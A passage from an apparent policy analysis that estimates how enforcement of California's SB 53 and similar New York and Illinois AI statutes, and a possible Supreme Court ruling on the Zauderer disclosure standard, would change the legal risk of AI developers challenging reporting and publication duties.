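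Enforcement could quickly change companies' incentives. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," according to Mission Local. A developer has little reason to spend money fighting a law that costs it almost nothing. Its first $1 million penalty claim would give it a reason to fight, but such a claim looks less imminent because the state chose older laws for its case against OpenAI.

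Strengthening the statutes could also raise the risk that courts block them. OpenAI, several safety groups and state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, want changes after the Hugging Face attack. A broader list of reportable incidents would add little legal risk if the reports stayed confidential. A duty to publish each report, or to warn users that a model is dangerous, would be much easier to challenge in court, whether it came from a legislature or from New York's new AI office.

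A Supreme Court ruling could raise or lower these estimates. If the Court limited *Zauderer* to misleading advertising, the estimates for every duty to publish would probably double or triple. If it approved *Zauderer* review for all factual disclosures about products, the estimates for release reports would fall sharply, but those for safety frameworks might not, because the frameworks are mostly plans.

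A suit against the New York or Illinois statute in the next few months would show that developers are more willing to sue than the estimates assume, and the figures for that statute's duties should at least double. If nobody has sued by the spring of 2028, the figures should fall by more than half, because a judge would have only a few months left to issue an order.
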